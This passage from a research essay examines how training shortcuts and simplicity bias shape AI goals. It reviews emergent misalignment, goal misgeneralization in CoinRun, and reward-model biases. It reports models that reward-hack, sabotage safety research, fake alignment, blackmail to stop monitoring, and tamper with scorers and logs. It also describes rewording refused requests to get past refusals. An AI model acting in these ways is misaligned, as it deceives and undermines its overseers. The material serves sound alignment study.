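While the model is writing an answer, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

A positive *α* makes flattery more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The list *v* is often called a persona vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses persona vectors for traits including malice, humour and sycophancy, which it defines as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors rival methods designed specifically to change sycophancy.

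The vector contains thousands of numbers, but researchers compute them from the model's own activations, so the model must already distinguish flattering answers from ordinary ones in some form. Once researchers have the vector, a single number controls how strongly the model flatters, which is close to what the pointer argument describes.

However, increasing flattery takes no more information than reducing it, since the two adjustments differ only in the sign of *α*, which is one bit. If training selected whichever adjustment took the least information, we would have almost no reason to expect one rather than the other.

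The experiments with few parameters have the same limitation. Researchers chose a behaviour, trained or steered the model toward it, and found that a small change was enough. This shows that the model already had most of the capacity. It doesn't show that training would make that change if another small change fitted the data equally well. To predict which change training would make, researchers would need to compare both in the same model, as Lovering and colleagues did for grammar and its shortcuts.

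### Broad harm from insecure code

One experiment did let training determine which solution the model learned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model could have fitted this data by learning only to write insecure code.

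The model's behaviour changed on subjects unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues asked it open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious. In some it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

A control experiment suggests that the model had picked up on the intention behind the code. Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security class and the assistant was no longer deceiving the user. Training on this version did not produce the broad change.

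This is some of the best evidence that abstractions are easy for large models to use. The pretrained model could already represent a malicious or deceptive speaker, and shifting toward that character was enough to fit all the training examples. A habit restricted to code might need the same shift plus a condition that turns it on only for code. The model could fit the data without that condition because every example involved code. It could learn a condition when fitting the data required one. When Betley and colleagues mixed in secure examples and made the insecure ones depend on a trigger phrase, the model gave the broadly harmful answers mainly when the phrase was present.

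The result gives much less support to the claim that training will select the intended goal. The abstraction the model learned was harmful, and the developers of an ordinary coding assistant would not have predicted it from the code alone. The effects of training on narrow examples of good behaviour might spread in the same way, but that depends on which trait the model most easily links to those examples. Helpful answers, for example, could fit either a general wish to help or a general wish to please.

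The model also didn't learn one consistent character. Most of its answers to the open-ended questions were still acceptable, and it refused harmful requests far more often than a model trained to comply with them. It's reasonable to call what it learned a general trait, but fine-tuning seems to have made that trait more likely to appear without making it the only influence on the model's behavior.

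### Surface shortcuts in current language models

Larger models still use surface features. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied models that associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject. If most questions with a certain sequence of parts of speech are about geography, a model can use that sequence as a cue for geography. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may then give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar pattern.

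In "Learning the Wrong Lessons", Shaib et al. (2025) trained OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters on artificial data that linked grammatical patterns with topics. The models then did worse on factual questions when the pattern and topic no longer matched. The researchers found signs of the same problem in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. They also got GPT-4o and an OLMo-2 model to answer some requests the models would normally refuse, by wording the requests in a grammatical pattern associated with a harmless topic.

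This matters because developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests. Thanks to pretraining, the models could usually understand what the requests meant, but the sentence pattern still influenced what they did. Pretraining had not stopped them from learning surface cues wherever the data contained them.

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, looked for a less superficial shortcut. They gave six language models 1,360 scenarios that called for causal reasoning and counted how often the models relied on association alone. For example, towns with more firefighters may have more fires, but that doesn't mean hiring firefighters causes fires. The rate ranged from 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and was 3.7% for GPT-5.2, the newest of the six.

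When Chang and Geng asked GPT-5.2 to retry the cases it had got wrong, with feedback only on the outcome, it corrected about a quarter of them. With a critique of its causal reasoning, it corrected 78%. The critique itself gave the model some help, but the difference suggests that the model often had the ability to reason correctly and didn't use it. Chang and Geng didn't train any of the language models, so their results are weak evidence about why the shortcut was there. The low rates also show that the better models used it only occasionally.

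Other work from 2026 examines the order in which language models learn. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns features one at a time. Early in learning a feature of strength *λ*, its weight *v* grows according to

*τ* · d*v*/d*t* = *λ*²*v*²

where *τ* sets the time scale. If the weight starts at a small value *v*₀, the feature takes off after a time of about *τ* / (*λ*²*v*₀). A feature that is twice as strong in the data therefore takes off in about a quarter of the time. This resembles the linear account of spectral bias.

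Gangavarapu and colleagues then tested a remedy on four pretrained language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. They used a small model to find the examples that took longest to learn, then repeated those examples when fine-tuning the larger models. Accuracy on mathematics rose by up to 18% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that a preference for easy features can still hold back a pretrained model. But repeating difficult examples could help for other reasons, and they didn't test whether the models had been using a surface feature instead of the intended one.

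### Measuring the crossover

The grammar experiments could be adapted to test the features that matter in the debate about goals. Warstadt and colleagues found that models pretrained on more text needed fewer corrective examples, and almost none for some tasks at about 30 billion words. Researchers could repeat the experiment with models pretrained on between a billion and many trillions of words, and replace grammar with truth. The true answer would always match the user's existing belief in the training data, but differ from it in the test.

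The main measurement would be how many examples of conflict between truth and agreement a model needs before it follows truth. If pretraining makes truth the easier feature to use, this number should fall toward zero as pretraining grows. If it levelled off well above zero, developers would still have to find and include such examples, however much text they had used in pretraining. A rising number would mean that pretraining had done more to make agreement easy to use than to make truth easy to use.

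To make the results comparable, researchers would need to vary the amount of text separately from model size and check that every model could learn each feature on its own. They would also need to test both supervised training and reinforcement learning, because Morris and colleagues found a large difference between them. To test whether extractability causes the choice, they could give some models extra training that makes truth easier to detect and leaves agreement unchanged, then see whether those models follow truth more often after fine-tuning.

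Developers would need to know the crossover for each shortcut in their training data, including those nobody has noticed yet, because a result for one pair of features may not hold for another. RoBERTa ignored the word "the" but often relied on capitalization. Similarly, a model might come to rely on truth rather than agreement, but still rely on a confident tone rather than truth.

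## Whether learned goals follow the easiest cue

A model that followed truth rather than agreement in every such test might still not have truth as its goal, because a feature can decide a single answer without guiding a plan. Goals are easier to observe in agents that play simple video games, because an agent takes many actions in a row, and researchers can move the object that earned it reward and see where the agent goes. Evidence from language models is less direct, because a habit, a goal of getting reward and the model's idea of what kind of AI it is can all lead to the same behaviour in training.

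### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, the game behind Hubinger's example of the gold coin. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

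An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it by accident in many levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so their agent may not have ignored the coin completely.

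The agent could learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at following it. That would be 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, the size in *CoinRun*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level later followed coins anywhere.

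In a maze, it was harder to stop an agent from relying on location. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged that region. The agent kept using location until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

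"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons to expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may use simpler features, or it may be denser, so the agent can make progress on it more often. The second reason might explain how an agent behaved in a maze where it earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

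In these experiments, the agent's pursuit of keys is the closest counterpart to the human taste for sweetness. Keys were scarce and useful in training, and the agent kept seeking them after they became plentiful, as people do with sugar.

### What makes these proxies goals

Langosco and colleagues define a goal by how well it explains behaviour. They compare two explanations of a sequence of actions, *τ*, and count the system as pursuing a goal if

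*p*(agent)(*τ*) > *p*(device)(*τ*)

The left side is the probability of the system's actions if it is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is their probability if it is following some fixed policy, averaged over possible policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the inequality holds in the new conditions but the system earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a system that kept going to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting position changed.

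A system can meet this standard without representing a goal or searching for ways to achieve it. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, the subject of Hubinger and colleagues' arguments about proxies.

The CoinRun system also learned two different proxies, because its training method uses two components. The critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, learned to give high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses actions and learns from the critic's estimates, learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall.

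### Colour, shape and chance

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze to find out why. These agents' choice between gem and line depended on the line's colour.

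They argue that the agents had not learned "yellow" at all. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it using either one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, the same agent can see both objects and may choose the line.

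To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents with a preference split roughly evenly between the two. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The remaining variation suggests that some agents had learned something else, possibly including shape.

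Simplicity bias helps explain why the agents used a single grid, since that was enough to find the line. It doesn't explain why a particular agent used red or green, because the two were about equally easy. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels, changed the outcome.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one, by chance, was competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So a strong preference for easy cues across many training runs may not predict what a particular run will produce.

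An unintended effect of image processing may have contributed to the original result. Shrinking the images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the gem was more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense. But after Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

### Length and agreement in reward models

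Developers often fine-tune a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. An answer's length is a very easy cue for this network to use. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answer was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477.

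The oldest reward model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The effect of a cue on the score can therefore reverse even when the cue remains easy to detect.

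Fein and colleagues could remove much of the length bias with a single direction in the network's activations. They found this direction, *p*, in the same way as a persona vector, by comparing padded answers with concise ones, and scaled it to length 1. They then removed it from each new list of activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

Removing the bias toward agreeing with the user did not work well. One suggested explanation is that the features behind such biases correlate with quality and with one another, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias. Agreement, for instance, is often a sign of a good answer, since users are often right. Researchers can still control flattery in a language model with a single persona vector, because a vector can increase flattery without capturing everything that produces it, whereas removing a bias requires finding all of it.

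*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) shows how harmful agreement can be as a cue. In one experiment, a small reward model was trained on data in which agreement with the user often coincided with the correct answer. In the worst test condition, the model was right 47% of the time, about the same as random scoring.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spaces. Reward models also have deeper biases, such as preferences for certain values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that those built on Llama models favour agency (roughly, competence and independence), while those built on Gemma models favour communion (warmth and connection with others).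 The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, so it came from what the models had learned before fine-tuning.

A reward model's bias toward length isn't a goal, because the model only gives scores. The bias matters for goals when developers use those scores to train another model. The reward model uses length as a shortcut to predict human judgement. The second model earns more reward by writing long answers, so simplicity bias isn't needed to explain why it learns to write them.

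### A general aim at pleasing the reward model

A model trained on biased rewards could learn a separate habit for each bias or a general aim of pleasing the reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that its training had not rewarded. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* repeats the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and concludes from tests outside the training conditions that this model had also internalized the aim of pleasing reward models.

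A collection of cue-based drives wouldn't cover a new bias, so a model that exploits one is good evidence of a general aim. That aim needn't be reward itself, since a model could try to do whatever reward models rate highly because it has learned that it is the kind of AI that does so. Marks and colleagues also deliberately gave their model a hidden objective, using synthetic documents. Their result shows that a language model can learn a general aim and apply it to new cases, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary training would produce that aim instead of separate habits.

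### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

Reward hacking means getting reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, trained models in coding environments where this was possible. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned in unrelated tests. When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated, but their misconduct didn't spread to the unrelated tests.

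Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told the model about two ways to cheat, one of which was to end the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more willing to help with misuse, to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. With the inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about the same on tests of these behaviors as models that had never learned to cheat.

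A shallow cue can explain the cheating, since a model could learn to end the program early in any coding task, but it can't explain the blackmail. A general goal of getting reward explains more of the results, because a model with that goal might also try to avoid being monitored. But the inoculation prompt did not change which programs earned reward, so it isn't clear why it would stop that goal from spreading.

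The results fit better with a change in the model's self-image, meaning what it has learned about how the AI character it plays behaves. A model that cheats when it shouldn't is acting like an untrustworthy character, who might also blackmail people, but if the instructions permit cheating, the same behaviour fits a cooperative character. Similarly, when models trained on insecure code became broadly harmful, the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

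Models learn to cheat more reliably than they spread from cheating to wider misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from two families. When the prompt described the hacks but prohibited them, all four models still learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One small model had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. In two training runs that differed only in their random seed, it framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, this replication also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The spread therefore seems to depend on the model and partly on chance, as the choice of colour did in the maze.

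### A broad character with a cheap trigger

Inoculation prompting may also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code written for a security class, which had seemed harmless in the original experiment. The model did give harmful answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They also trained models with inoculation prompts and found that similar prompts, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring out the harmful behaviour.

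Models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data showed the same pattern. In one dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another mixture, 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. The model's answers were almost never harmful unless the prompt asked for them as a Python string, in which case 22.3% were.

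These models seem to have learned an abstract character and a superficial cue that triggers it, much as the sound of running water triggers dam-building in beavers. Asking whether a model learned a shallow cue or a self-image can therefore be misleading, because the cue can trigger a behaviour that the self-image shapes.

Most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used supervised training on examples from other sources. Training a model on its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem without eliminating it. Adding written reasoning to the examples also helped.

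### What a model reads about AI

If a model's self-image affects how its training generalizes, text about AI systems might influence its goals before fine-tuning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers varied the amount of text about AI in the pretraining data, then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

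| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added text | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on this text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model had chosen it 45% of the time before fine-tuning, but random guessing would give 50%, so it may have had little preference either way. The model trained on more text about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned after fine-tuning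 than the ordinary one, which we wouldn't expect from a simple self-image explanation.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) later tested a stronger model, with discouraging results. Researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason. On questions close to the documents, the effect was in the expected direction but smaller. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or acted as an agent, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI led to similar behaviour overall. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made alignment more prominent to the model. The researchers added no safety training and tried only one kind of document, so the effects of other approaches may last longer.

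Jose and Stastny found that a model's stated beliefs may not control how later training affects it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

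A second set of documents did work as intended. It associated reward hackers with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model did not strongly associate the two, and learning to cheat made it more consequentialist only if it had first been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny infer that their documents could add a new association but could not override the one between cheating and bad character, which the model presumably learned from far more text in pretraining. They tested only one model and one coding environment, and larger sets of documents might do better.

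This offers some support for the idea that simplicity depends on what a model already knows. If a model already associates cheating with bad character, "bad character" may be a short description of cheating. But nobody measured that description length before training, so the explanation could easily become what Carlsmith called trivial simplicity.

### Cheap goals and flawed rewards

In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues point out, the model scores poorly on the training reward in the new conditions. When the reward itself is wrong, the model scores well by doing something the developers didn't want. The earlier sum of a goal's length and its misfit with the ratings can express both cases:

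advantage of the proxy = bits saved in describing it + bits saved in fitting the reward

When the coin is always at the end of the level, moving right fits the reward exactly as well as seeking the coin, so the second term is zero and only the agent's inductive bias can favour moving right. In Jose and Stastny's coding problems, the tests were wrong and an honest solution could not pass. The second term was therefore large, and the reward would have favoured cheating even if honesty were much simpler. The behavioural selection model predicts the same, because training strengthens the patterns that lead to reward.

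The reward explains the cheating, but not the blackmail that followed, since no training task rewarded or punished blackmail. A model that cheats only on coding tests and one with a generally bad character would have earned the same reward. The experiment therefore involves both kinds of failure:

| Behaviour | Did it earn more in training than the intended behaviour? | What simplicity could explain |
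|---|---|---|
| Running past the coin | No, both earned the same | Why the agent learned to move right |
| Padding answers for a reward model that likes length | Yes | Why the reward model learned to use length |
| Cheating on incorrect tests | Yes | Perhaps which way of cheating came first |
| Blackmail after learning to cheat | Training did not test it | How far the misconduct spread |

Incidents outside controlled experiments are harder to classify. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, Redwood Research and the evaluation organization METR investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried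 to tamper with logs.

A recent theory tries to show that rewarding only final answers leads to shortcuts even when the reward makes no mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, assume that a shortcut *S* predicts the reward so well in training that the real reasoning *C* adds nothing. They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training should then favour the shortcut, and for a model that relies on it, the average error in new conditions is at least

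(1 − *η*) · *δ*

Here *η* is the share of possible problems on which the shortcut agrees with the real reasoning, and *δ* is the minimum average error on the rest. If *η* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.5, the overall error is at least 0.1. More training examples of the same kind don't change *η*, so they don't lower the bound.

This matches CoinRun, where the agent would have learned nothing about the coin from more levels with the coin at the end. But anyone who accepts the second assumption has already accepted most of the conclusion. Chen and colleagues define ease of learning by the number of examples a model needs when it starts from random parameters, whereas language models have already been pretrained when reinforcement learning starts. If pretraining has made the real reasoning easier to use than the shortcut, the argument no longer predicts that training will favour the shortcut.

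They also argue that rewarding each step of the reasoning would rule out shortcuts, because a model that only guesses the answer can't produce valid steps. That may be true in mathematics. For honesty or helpfulness, a judge would have to score the steps, and the model could learn the judge's biases as well.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers could use the planned comparison of truth and agreement to test whether models learn to agree with users because agreement is easier to learn or because the reward is flawed. To do this, they could train three groups of models. In the first, the user would always be right, so truth and agreement would earn the same reward. In the other two, the user would be wrong in 5% of the examples, and the reward would follow truth in the second group and agreement in the third. If models in the first group agreed with mistaken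 users in later tests, that would show a bias toward agreement. If only the third group did so, the reward would be the better explanation. If even the second group did so, the bias would be strong enough to outweigh some contrary evidence.

A different test could show what a model has learned from cheating. Researchers could train it to cheat on coding problems, then give it a writing task and truthfully tell it that the grader gives full marks to any answer containing a certain irrelevant word. A reward-seeker would add the word, while a model with only a coding habit would have no reason to. The researchers could then give the model a chance to lie when lying could neither improve its grade nor protect its future influence. A lie in that case would be better explained by the model seeing itself as bad than by it seeking reward. Researchers would need to run both tests with and without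 superficial cues from the coding tasks, because Dubiński and colleagues' results show that a model can behave well until such a cue appears.

Researchers could also change the model's self-image directly while keeping the reward the same. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can acquire different values if they were first trained on documents that explain the fine-tuned behaviour differently. Researchers could use the same method to give copies of a model different explanations of why an AI might cheat, then train all the copies identically on faulty tests. If the copies cheated equally often but differed in their other misconduct, the reward could not explain the difference.

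All these experiments need many training runs. Golechha and colleagues used two random seeds for each model they trained on synthetic documents. If a kind of misconduct develops in one run out of ten, there is an 81% chance that it won't appear in either of two runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of not seeing it below 5%.
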